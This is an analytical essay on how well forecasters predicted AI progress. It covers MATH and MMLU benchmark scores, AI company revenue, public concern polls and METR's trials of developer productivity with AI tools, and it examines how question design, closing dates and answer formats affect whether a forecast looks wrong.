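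In 2021, the only MATH scores came from the paper that introduced the benchmark, so nobody could have measured the right slope from them. The paper did show how scores changed with model size. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) tested versions of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Scores rose from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases, to around 10^35 parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues rightly called this impractical and concluded that progress would need new methods.

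### Rates from other benchmarks

When a benchmark is too new to have a history, a forecaster can look at how fast scores rose on earlier benchmarks in their first year. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland writes that he gave too little weight to how quickly scores rise on new language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, for example, AI systems passed the human score in about a year and a half. He credits the point to a comment by Owain Evans, who gave the example of LAMBADA, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

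That is a gain of 2.50 in log-odds. The same gain would have taken MATH from 6.9% to about 47%, close to the actual 50.3%. Both LAMBADA figures match the original papers, but those papers also show that the comparison is weaker than it looks.

LAMBADA consists of about 10,000 passages from novels, each with its last word missing. People can guess the word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) scored 7.3% by picking a random capitalised word from the passage, which sometimes works because almost half of the answers are names. The language models they tested scored 0% or 0.1%, partly because the team had excluded passages that similar models found easy.

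Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension*, then noticed that the missing word appears in the passage 83% of the time. They trained models on 1.8 million passages with this property and had them choose a word from the passage. The models scored up to 49.0%. They submitted the first version of the paper in October 2016, four months after the benchmark came out. On ordinary passages from the same novels, their best system scored only 9.3%, compared with 21.9% for one of the original language models. Much of the jump therefore came from fitting a system to how this test was built.

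The choice of starting score also matters. Chu and colleagues found that choosing the most common word in the passage, ignoring words like "the", scores 11.7%. If that had been the published record, the gain would have been smaller. If the best language model's 0.1% had been the record, the gain would have been enormous. This table applies these gains, and those on two other benchmarks in Steinhardt's post, to MATH's 6.9%:

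| Earlier case | Gain in log-odds | Score it implies for MATH |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, from the best language model (0.1% to 49.0%) | 6.87 | 99% |
| LAMBADA, from a random capitalised word (7.3% to 49.0%) | 2.50 | 47% |
| LAMBADA, from the most common word (11.7% to 49.0%) | 1.98 | 35% |
| Another benchmark, in about six months (67% to 90%) | 1.49 | 25% |
| MMLU, July 2020 to December 2021 (43.9% to 60.0%) | 0.65 | 12% |

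The MMLU row gives almost exactly the crowd's forecast. Someone could have picked that row to defend the crowd, or the second row to criticise it. An example chosen after the result is known is weak evidence, and Evans admitted that he was judging with hindsight.

Adversarial CIFAR-10 is a counterexample from the contest itself. Progress on it was slow, and the result fell short of the forecast. A gain of 2.50 from a score of just 50% would have meant 92%, but the result was 66.6%. One could object that researchers had worked on fooling image classifiers for years, so this benchmark wasn't in its first year and belongs in a different reference class. That distinction is sensible, but a forecaster gets credit for it only if she makes it before seeing the results.

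A fairer approach is to write down a rule for choosing cases before looking up any scores. The rule might include every language benchmark from the past five years whose first published score was below 20%. The forecaster then records the best score one year later for each, including those with no improvement, and uses the median gain for her central estimate and the spread of gains for her interval. When Lifland wrote in 2022, he hadn't seen a thorough analysis of this kind. Steinhardt used a published chart of progress on well-known benchmarks, which showed large early gains followed by slower ones. Such a chart may overstate the usual speed of progress, because benchmarks that nobody makes progress on are less likely to become well known.

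Even a rough search would have improved the crowd's interval more than its central estimate. Cases that imply anything from 12% to 47% make it hard to call a score above 20% extremely unlikely, though they don't justify forecasting 47%. Evans thought even a score of 80% should get more than a 5% chance, since so few people had tried the benchmark and the existing models might have been failing because they couldn't do basic arithmetic.

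### What changed for MATH

The score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a model that Google built on top of PaLM, its general language model. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, report scores at several stages, so we can see roughly where the gain came from:

| System | MATH score | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, the record in 2021 | 6.9% | |
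| PaLM, a model 360 times as large | 8.8% | 0.26 |
| Minerva, which is PaLM with more training on mathematical text | 33.6% | 1.66 |
| Minerva with a majority vote among 64 answers | 50.3% | 0.69 |

Increasing model size alone raised the score very little, as the 2021 paper had predicted. Almost two-thirds of the gain came from training on web pages and scientific papers full of mathematics. Steinhardt explains that formulas were often filtered out of earlier collections of web text, so previous models had been trained on few of them. The extra training helped at every size, and the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1%, well above the full-sized PaLM.

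For the majority vote, the model attempts each problem many times, with some randomness, and submits its most common answer. Suppose 30% of its attempts reach the right answer and the other 70% are scattered over a dozen wrong answers, none of which comes up more than 10% of the time. The vote will then almost always be right, even though a single attempt is usually wrong.

Minerva also wrote out its reasoning step by step before answering. The table doesn't show how much this helped, because the examples in the prompt contained worked solutions. It can't account for Minerva's score by itself, or PaLM would have scored higher than 8.8%.

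With voting, the 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva scored 43.4%. The 2021 calculation had implied that a model would need 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, but this version of Minerva had fewer than GPT-3, which had scored 5.2%. The relationship between size and score may have been accurate for models trained and tested in the old way, but it could not be used to predict how models trained and tested differently would score.

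Forecasters could have known some of this in September 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that training on school mathematics let a model match one 130 times larger, which strongly suggested that the right training text mattered more than size. They had also tested six university students on 20 problems each. The lowest score was 40%, from a student who didn't like mathematics, so people without unusual talent could solve many of the problems. Researchers working on computer code had already found that generating many solutions and choosing among them improved results.

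Forecasters had misleading evidence about step-by-step reasoning. When Hendrycks and colleagues had their models write out a solution before answering, accuracy fell. The papers that made this technique work for large models, and the one that introduced majority voting for it, came out in 2022, after the contest closed. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that MATH was a pointless benchmark because it was so far beyond what models could do.

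I wouldn't blame anyone for failing to forecast 50%. But a forecaster who had read the paper closely could have seen that a large company could fix one of the main obstacles, a shortage of mathematical text, within a year if it wanted to. For that reason, the crowd should have given scores above 20% more than a very small probability.

### Two ways to get the rate wrong

A forecast as low as 12.7% could come from ignoring the base rate, by never checking how quickly scores rose on earlier benchmarks. It could also come from a base rate carefully calculated from results from a time when methods were different. The number alone doesn't show which mistake was made, and the two need different remedies.

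Lifland's account of his own forecast mostly describes the first mistake. He gave too little weight to the record of earlier benchmarks and underestimated how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models. Looking up a dozen past cases would have helped him.

A forecaster who relied on the trend in scores with model size had real data and did the arithmetic correctly, but would have ended up more confident in a low forecast than someone who had read nothing. A useful check is to ask how those scores were produced. If they come from one team's first attempts, or if nobody has yet tried a technique that works on a neighbouring task, the trend may not last and the forecast interval should be much wider, especially on the high side.

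We don't know which mistake most of the crowd made, because few of the forecasters explained their reasoning. They were competing on Hypermind for a fixed pool of money, so explaining it would only have helped their rivals.

A rate from an earlier period can also be too fast. The jump in MATH scores with Minerva in June 2022 came largely from adding mathematical text to the training data and voting among sampled answers. Anyone who then assumed that scores would keep rising at that year's rate was relying on a gain that introducing these methods could produce only once.

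### The forecasts for 2023

In July 2022, Steinhardt tried the exercise himself. He and his research group spent an hour listing considerations, looking up figures and comparing forecasts for June 2023. His median for MATH was 73%, with an 80% interval from 55% to 90%, and the result was 69.6%. This table compares his forecast with the other options at the time:

| Forecast for MATH in June 2023 | Score |
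|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% |
| LAMBADA's pace after its first jump | 56% |
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% |
| Straight line in points, slowed to 60% of its pace | 71% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% |
| Metaculus median, July 2022 | 74% |
| Straight line in points | 85% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 88% |
| **Result** | **69.6%** |

LAMBADA was a poor guide to the second year, though it had looked like a good guide to the first. *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019) reports that the best LAMBADA score was still only 63.24%, reached by GPT-2 more than two years after the jump to 49%. At that pace, MATH would have gained six points in a year, but it gained 19. The lines that assumed no slowdown overshot by about as much. Of these, the log-odds line did worst, despite its advantages near the ceiling.

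The slowed line came closest, but its 60% figure was a guess. Steinhardt reasoned that progress usually slows after a first jump and that there were still plenty of easy improvements to make. A guess of 40% would have given a forecast of 64%, and a guess of 80% would have given 78%.

He had a second line of reasoning, which didn't use a base rate at all. He listed the improvements that someone could make to Minerva and estimated what each would add:

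- about 8 points from a better way of choosing among answers
- about 5 from more training on mathematics
- about 4 from a better-trained version of PaLM
- 3 to 5 from better prompts for step-by-step reasoning

He didn't expect all of them to happen, and estimated a median gain of 21 points if a large company made the attempt. This also leads to 71%. He then raised his forecast to 73% because Metaculus was higher, which moved it slightly further from the result.

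Steinhardt reviewed this reasoning a year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*. The new record came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics, and several of the improvements on his list had contributed. But he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, and that a new system could be worse than Minerva in some respects. This one had much less extra training on mathematics, 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) against Minerva's 26 billion. OpenAI had also found a better way of choosing among answers, which added about 10 points, but that result didn't count because the training had used problems the rules prohibited. Some of his errors cancelled out, so his forecast was a little better than his reasoning.

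On MMLU, Steinhardt's median was 82% and the result was 86.4%. He had an unusually solid starting point, because Minerva was much better than the record holder, Chinchilla, on the science and mathematics questions, which make up a third of the test. Using the better model on each part would have raised the score from 67.5% to 74.2% with no new research. Hypermind's median forecast for a year later was only 72.5%. While the forecasters could still change it, Steinhardt said publicly that it looked too low.

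Planned Obsolescence quotes Steinhardt's finding that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his median was a little high for MATH and a little low for MMLU. Two results are too few to show that he is well calibrated, but he had badly underestimated progress in 2021 and did much better a year later, after spending an hour on past rates and likely improvements.

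Metaculus users became too optimistic about MATH as June 2023 approached, but their longer-range forecast was too cautious. In *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, their final median for June 2023 was 76.3%, and the result was below even their 25th percentile of 70.7%. In July 2022 their median for June 2025 was 88%, and the record reached 94.8% six months before that date. The gain in log-odds was 0.82 between June 2022 and June 2023, then 2.07 over the next 18 months, or about 1.4 a year, so a forecast that extended the slower rate from the first year would also have been too low.

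## Forecasting revenue, public concern and productivity

Forecasters can predict how fast benchmark scores will rise and still misjudge revenue, public concern and productivity. Respondents to the AI Digest survey came close on most benchmarks for 2025, but they expected about half the revenue that the leading AI companies reached and about three times the public concern that pollsters found. In the same year, software developers and outside experts predicted that AI tools would speed up programmers in an experiment, but the tools slowed them down.

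### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) write in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they promoted the survey on Twitter, through a mailing list and among people they knew, so it probably reached mostly people who already followed AI forecasting.

Epoch AI reports that 73% of the 421 AI Digest respondents claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The researchers in Grace's survey of December 2024 said 2042, though the AI Digest question covered only cognitive tasks. Three-quarters of the AI Digest respondents gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Few groups expected faster progress, so general scepticism about AI can't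 explain the cases where these respondents guessed too low.

These are the median forecasts for the end of 2025 and the results:

| Question | Figure at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
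| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises cybersecurity risk to medium | low | 60% chance | yes |
| OpenAI raises model autonomy risk to medium | low | 65% chance | yes |
| OpenAI raises chemical, biological and nuclear risk to high | medium | 30% chance | yes |
| OpenAI raises persuasion risk to high | medium | 40% chance | no ruling |
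| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right because it combined early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the record score jumped from 2% to 24%. By Epoch AI's account, the median was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered before the announcement and the rest after. If a larger share had answered early, the overall median would have been less accurate.

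Binksmith and colleagues excluded o3's score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because it came from the best of five attempts. Under the survey's rules, the record in December 2024 was 62%, so a forecast of 65% was still possible.

On Cybench, part of the error came from the starting figure. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already tested OpenAI's o1 and got 45%. Going from 35% to the median forecast of 62% is a gain of 1.11 in log-odds, and the same gain from 45% leads to 71%. A forecast of 71% would have cut the error from 20 points to 11. Epoch AI found two other causes in the explanations that some respondents wrote. Some hadn't extended the existing trend, and many thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

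The survey gives little support for the idea that human-level AI is on track for 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped run the survey, says that accurate benchmark forecasts would naively suggest this. But people who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest and scored slightly worse, by a margin that could easily be chance.

### OpenAI's risk ratings

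OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework during the year, which left three questions about its ratings. The median probabilities for these add up to 1.55, so the group expected one or two of the ratings to rise. All three did. If the questions were independent, the chance of all three rising was about 12%, which is too high to conclude that the forecasts were wrong.

The reasoning behind the 30% was weak, though. A model could earn a high rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving anyone with basic training meaningful help in creating a threat. Many respondents argued that truly new threats were beyond the models. But an event that can happen in two ways is at least as likely as the more likely of the two, so an argument against only one of them doesn't justify a low probability. Epoch AI agrees with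 the respondents about new threats but judges that GPT-5.2 met the second condition. This ruling is less firm than the others. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved because OpenAI had changed how it tracked the risk.

### Why the revenue forecast was half the result

Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The survey page listed $3.6 billion for OpenAI, $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI, a total of $4.7 billion. But OpenAI's figure was from August 2024. Epoch AI's retrospective estimates for the end of 2024 are about $5.5 billion for OpenAI and about $0.9 billion for Anthropic, a total of $6.4 billion before adding xAI's small share.

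Suppose that respondents took $4.7 billion as the year-end figure and multiplied it by the growth they expected. The median forecast then implies growth of 16 / 4.7, or 3.4 times. The same growth from the true starting point gives $21.8 billion. The result was 1.9 times the forecast, and that error splits into two factors:

30.4 / 16 = (21.8 / 16) × (30.4 / 21.8) = 1.36 × 1.40

The factor of 1.36 comes from the old baseline, and the factor of 1.40 comes from growth, which was 4.75 times instead of 3.4. In logarithms, the baseline accounts for 0.31 of a total error of 0.64, or 48%. Logarithms suit the problem because growth multiplies. In dollars, the split would depend on which error one corrected first.

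There is some evidence that people did reason by multiplying. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, predicted about $17 billion. On Planned Obsolescence she writes that she must have multiplied the baseline by a growth factor. She had also misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which was close to $17 billion, but multiplying an annualised baseline gives an annualised forecast. Few others seem to have misread the question. Of 33 written explanations, Epoch AI found nine that clearly used annualised revenue and two that clearly used the full year's.

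Whether respondents treated $4.7 billion as a year-end figure is less certain, because the survey page gave the August date. Someone who allowed for the extra four months needed growth of only about 2.6 times a year to reach $16 billion. Epoch AI's own reconstruction uses the growth rates that respondents mentioned, two to three times a year, and applies the top of that range to the true baseline. The choice between these readings changes the split a good deal:

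| How respondents may have reasoned | Growth per year | Forecast from the true $6.4 billion | Share of the error due to the old baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took $4.7 billion as the year-end figure | 3.4 times | $21.8 billion | 48% |
| Epoch AI's reconstruction | 3 times | $19.2 billion | 28% |
| Allowed for the age of OpenAI's figure | 2.6 times | $16.9 billion | 8% |

On every reading, respondents' low growth rate accounts for at least half of the error. They could have calculated a better rate from figures on the survey page. OpenAI's revenue had grown from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, or 2.25 times in eight months. Growth at the same pace for another 16 months gives $18.2 billion in December 2025. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in about 15 months, or 6.3 times a year, which gives another $6.3 billion. Forecasting the total of about $24.5 billion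 would have removed two-thirds of the error in log terms. The page also gave a reason for caution, since OpenAI's revenue had risen only from $3.4 billion in June to $3.6 billion in August. Extrapolating from those two points would have produced a forecast that was far too low.

OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025 was also on the page. A growing company earns more in December than in its average month. If revenue grows steadily by a factor g over the year, annualised revenue at the end of the year is g × ln(g) / (g − 1) times the year's total. For a company whose revenue triples, this multiple is 1.65, which would put OpenAI alone at about $19 billion. The median respondent forecast less than that for all three companies together.

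Anthropic's revenue projections were too low, even though companies have reasons to project high. The Information (2025) reported that Anthropic's "base case" for the year was $2 billion of revenue and its optimistic case was $4 billion. By the middle of the year, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $4 billion and OpenAI's had passed $10 billion, so the two companies were already close to the survey's forecast for December.

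The few people who answered the same question on Metaculus did little better at first. In February 2025, the median of seven forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) was $15.7 billion, and nine people in a Harvard student group gave $18.2 billion on Metaculus (2025). The last estimate on the Metaculus question was $29.8 billion.

### Why concern about AI barely moved

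Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. The median forecaster expected the share who name computers or advancing technology to rise to 2%. Epoch AI gives the result as 0.625%, though the figure depends on which months are averaged, and Cotra gives 1% for December alone. The forecast was off by a larger ratio than the revenue forecast, but in a poll of 1,000 people the gap is only between about six people and 20.

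Comparing AI with the other issues on Gallup's list would have helped forecasters. In April 2025, education, crime and race relations each stood at 2%, and abortion, terrorism and taxes each stood at 1%. A forecast of 2% for AI therefore meant that it would draw level with crime within a year. Some respondents forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses to alarm people.

It is hard for a new issue to register on this question, because people can become much more worried about AI without naming it ahead of everything else. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls public concern its forecasters' "biggest predictive error", since the Gallup figure had still not risen by August 2026. The forecasters think AI is on more people's minds and wonder if they chose the wrong measure. They may be right, but a forecaster who prefers another poll should name it before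 making the next forecast. Cotra would prefer to track AI's median rank among all issues but knows of no regular poll that measures it.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

The productivity forecasts were wrong even about the direction of AI's effect. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on that task.

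They finished 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR paid them $150 an hour and had them record their screens. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers defined each task before the draw, so AI couldn't inflate the results by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces. Earlier field studies were vulnerable to this because they counted lines of code or submissions.

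METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result:

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| **Measured** | **+19%** |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from +2% to +39%, so the forecasts were clearly too optimistic. It is less certain that AI slowed these developers down at all, since the interval almost reaches zero and only 16 took part. Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer in the raw averages, but by chance they were somewhat harder, and correcting for that reduces the estimated slowdown to 19%.

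The experts understood the question. They had seen details of the trial's design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and METR offered most of them up to $50 for accurate forecasts. The developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times, but they didn't know how AI would affect those times.

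The experts may have relied on the wrong reference class. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which AI sped up programmers by 56% and 21%. The midpoint is 38.5%, almost exactly what both groups of experts predicted, though that may be a coincidence. Those experiments used artificial tasks. In the experiment that found a 56% speedup, programmers wrote a very basic web server, a kind of program that appears many times in AI models' training data.

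The developers in METR's study worked on projects that averaged more than a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions. They knew these projects far better than any model did. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they lost more time on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects and the AI's unreliability. They warn against applying the result to small new projects, where AI might well save a lot of time.

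After many hours of using the tools, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, barely less than they had forecast. Daily use hadn't corrected their view, probably because they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%) and the new developers 4% less (interval −15% to +9%), though both intervals include zero.

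METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it harder to keep people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but that its data are "only very weak evidence" about how much.

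Secondhand accounts of the follow-up can mislead. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming tools, describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, but it went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and gets a speed-up of about 20%, but it uses assumptions that favour a high estimate to test how much selection could matter.

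The experts' forecast of 38% is now at the edge of the interval for the returning developers. It was still wrong, because it was a forecast of the effect of early-2025 tools. The experts may have correctly foreseen how the tools would develop but expected it too soon.

### How scores, revenue and usefulness come apart

A system can score well on a benchmark and still leave real work unfinished. Becker and colleagues found preliminary evidence that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution to tasks like those in the trial, but typically left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Many of these solutions might pass an automated test of whether the code works, but a person would still have to finish them before the project could accept them.

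Revenue from AI can rise without customers working any faster. Many of the developers in METR's trial kept using Cursor. Some found it made the work less effortful, and as a group they believed it saved time. Employers may also pay for AI well before it helps them. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in Fortune that firms must first reorganise, invest and train people.

Epoch AI suggests that the revenue figures may show AI becoming useful faster than even people with short timelines predict. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a survey answer because customers are paying. But revenue reflects what customers think they gain, and the developers METR studied were wrong about their own gains by almost 40 percentage points.

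Others expect revenue to follow capabilities closely. The AI Futures Project estimates that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks and rises by about 15 points a year. At that rate, the three companies' revenue would have grown from $6.4 billion to $64 billion in 2025, more than twice the actual figure. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year, but OpenAI's has not. The group's forecasters expect even Anthropic's growth to slow, and their median estimate of its current rate is five to seven times a year.

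### Which figures to watch

Forecasting revenue requires dated figures for each company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* describes a public collection of these, which shows OpenAI's revenue rising from $5 billion at the start of 2025 to $13 billion in August. Extending a simple trend through recent figures worked well that year. In October, Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) found that OpenAI's revenue was growing by a factor of 3.2 a year and projected that it would exceed $20 billion by December.

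Adding AI companies' revenues together can mislead because the companies count sales differently. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains that when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share. If customers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic on such a platform, combined revenue would rise even if nobody spent more.

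For benchmarks, the companies' announcements aren't enough, as the Cybench record showed, and a forecaster should also check the results that government institutes publish.

No single series measures productivity well enough. Self-reports are the easiest to get and the least reliable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling* reports median gains of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of the work. These can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, such as building a dashboard for their data. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. In the 2025 trial, developers thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI when they actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same bias would reduce a threefold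 gain to a twofold one, but nobody knows whether the bias is still that large.

Estimates based on records of finished work don't depend on people's memory. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long the work of 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would have taken without AI. On 8% of the days they worked in the second quarter of 2026, the estimate for a contributor's work that day was more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built something else.

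Output can also grow while the work of checking it grows faster. *Vibe Coding* describes Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, whose individual gains lasted into 2026 while review time, bugs per developer and incidents per submission grew several times as fast. A forecaster who counts only submitted code will miss these problems. Randomised trials remain the best test, and METR is considering shorter ones with higher pay, or with a fixed set of tasks that developers can't withhold.

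### The 2026 survey

A second edition of the survey, which closed on 25 January 2026, covered benchmark scores, revenue, the speed-up from AI and public opinion. Its questions resolve at the end of December, but some of Cotra's forecasts for 2026 can already be compared with events.

Her median forecast was that the three companies would reach $110 billion in annualised revenue by December, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were $60 billion and $300 billion. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June. If the three companies had 63% of that, they reached her median six months early.

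She also forecast that the longest time horizon at 50% success would be 24 hours by the end of the year, when the record was just under five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case progress was speeding up. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she already thought 24 hours was too low. Traders on the prediction market Manifold also expected fast progress. In March, on *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, they put about a 70% chance on a doubling time below four and a half months.

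For public concern, Cotra's median was 2%, the same figure that was too high in 2025.

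## Checking whether the question was at fault

A forecast can miss because the forecaster misjudged AI or because the question was faulty. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, withdrawing them without a ruling. They also had AI agents write and resolve 1,499 questions, and an expert checked 100 of the rulings by hand. Four were wrong: two had yes and no reversed, and two were on questions the agents should have annulled. At that rate, a forecaster with 50 resolved questions should expect about two wrong rulings.

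A fault in the question excuses a missed forecast only if fixing the fault would change the verdict. One can check this by working out the answer under the other reasonable reading and seeing whether the forecast still misses.

### Forecasting an event or other people's verdict on it

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first report of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. But it had asked the experts what percentage of the panel's members would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress, rather than how likely each scenario was.

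Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, noticed the difference, and the pseudonymous writer titotal worked out what followed from it. Bouchard compared it to an election. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote probably thinks his chance of winning is much higher than 55%.

Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is:

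0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The Institute scores these answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average, 36%. If it scored them by absolute error, her best answer would be the median, 20%. If she misread the question, she would say 23%. All three answers come from the same belief about AI, so nobody can recover the belief from the answer alone.

In December 2025 the Institute corrected the sentence, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This describes the question correctly, but it doesn't change the answers of panelists who misread the question. At least one superforecaster on the panel has said that he did, and he is unlikely to be the only one, since the text ran to three and a half pages.

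The Institute asked about a panel vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives a result that organisers can use to score and reward forecasts. Ezra Karger of the Institute adds that a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast what his colleagues will say. titotal replies that a single number mixes the panelist's view of AI with his view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognise it, or he may think the panel will choose at random.

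The list of scenarios was also flawed. In the "slow" scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less than that had no lower option. Others thought the slow scenario had already happened, according to one of the report's authors. Both groups could choose "slow" even though they disagreed widely about AI progress.

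Suppose 60% of the panel chooses "rapid" in 2030, and an expert had answered 23%. If she was forecasting the panel's vote, she missed by 37 points. If she was giving the probability of rapid progress, then something she thought had about a one in four chance has happened, which is hardly a mistake. An evaluator should find out which she meant before marking her down, but the record for this question doesn't show it.

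### The closing date

The 50.3% score on MATH came out on 30 June 2022, the day the Hypermind question resolved. If the question had closed a day earlier, the record would still have been 6.9%, and the crowd's forecast would have been about six points too high instead of 38 points too low.

That excuse covers only the forecast for 2022. The same crowd expected 21% by June 2023, when the record was 69.6%. Moving the date by a day, or even by several months, wouldn't make that forecast accurate. Evaluators can check any question with a fixed date in the same way, by looking up the answer a month before and a month after. If the verdict changes, the miss was mostly due to timing, and the next forecast in the series is better evidence.

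The date also matters because published scores can lag behind what systems can do. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, a model OpenAI already offered to the public, and it scored 19.1%. Nobody had previously published its score on the full test, so on 29 June anyone with access to that model and a suitable prompt could have nearly tripled the official record. A forecaster who expected 19% would have answered the question incorrectly despite correctly judging what the technology could do.

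### The form of the answer

Hypermind's limit on the width of some forecasts probably explains little of Eli Lifland's record. He gave only a 40% chance that the limit caused his miss on MMLU, and his MATH forecast was narrower than the site allowed. But he would have put more weight on high MATH scores if Hypermind had let him combine several curves into one forecast, as Metaculus does. An evaluator who has the original entries can check whether a forecaster reached the limit. A forecaster who stopped well short of it chose the narrow interval herself.

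The form of the answer can matter far more for very small probabilities. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percent. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. If two groups disagree about a small risk, the first thing to check is whether they answered in the same form.

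### Categories that disappear

After OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework, no rating remained to settle the AI Digest question about it. The Metaculus version, which stood at 15% at one point, was about whether OpenAI would report a score of "High or higher on Persuasion", before safeguards, for any of its systems.

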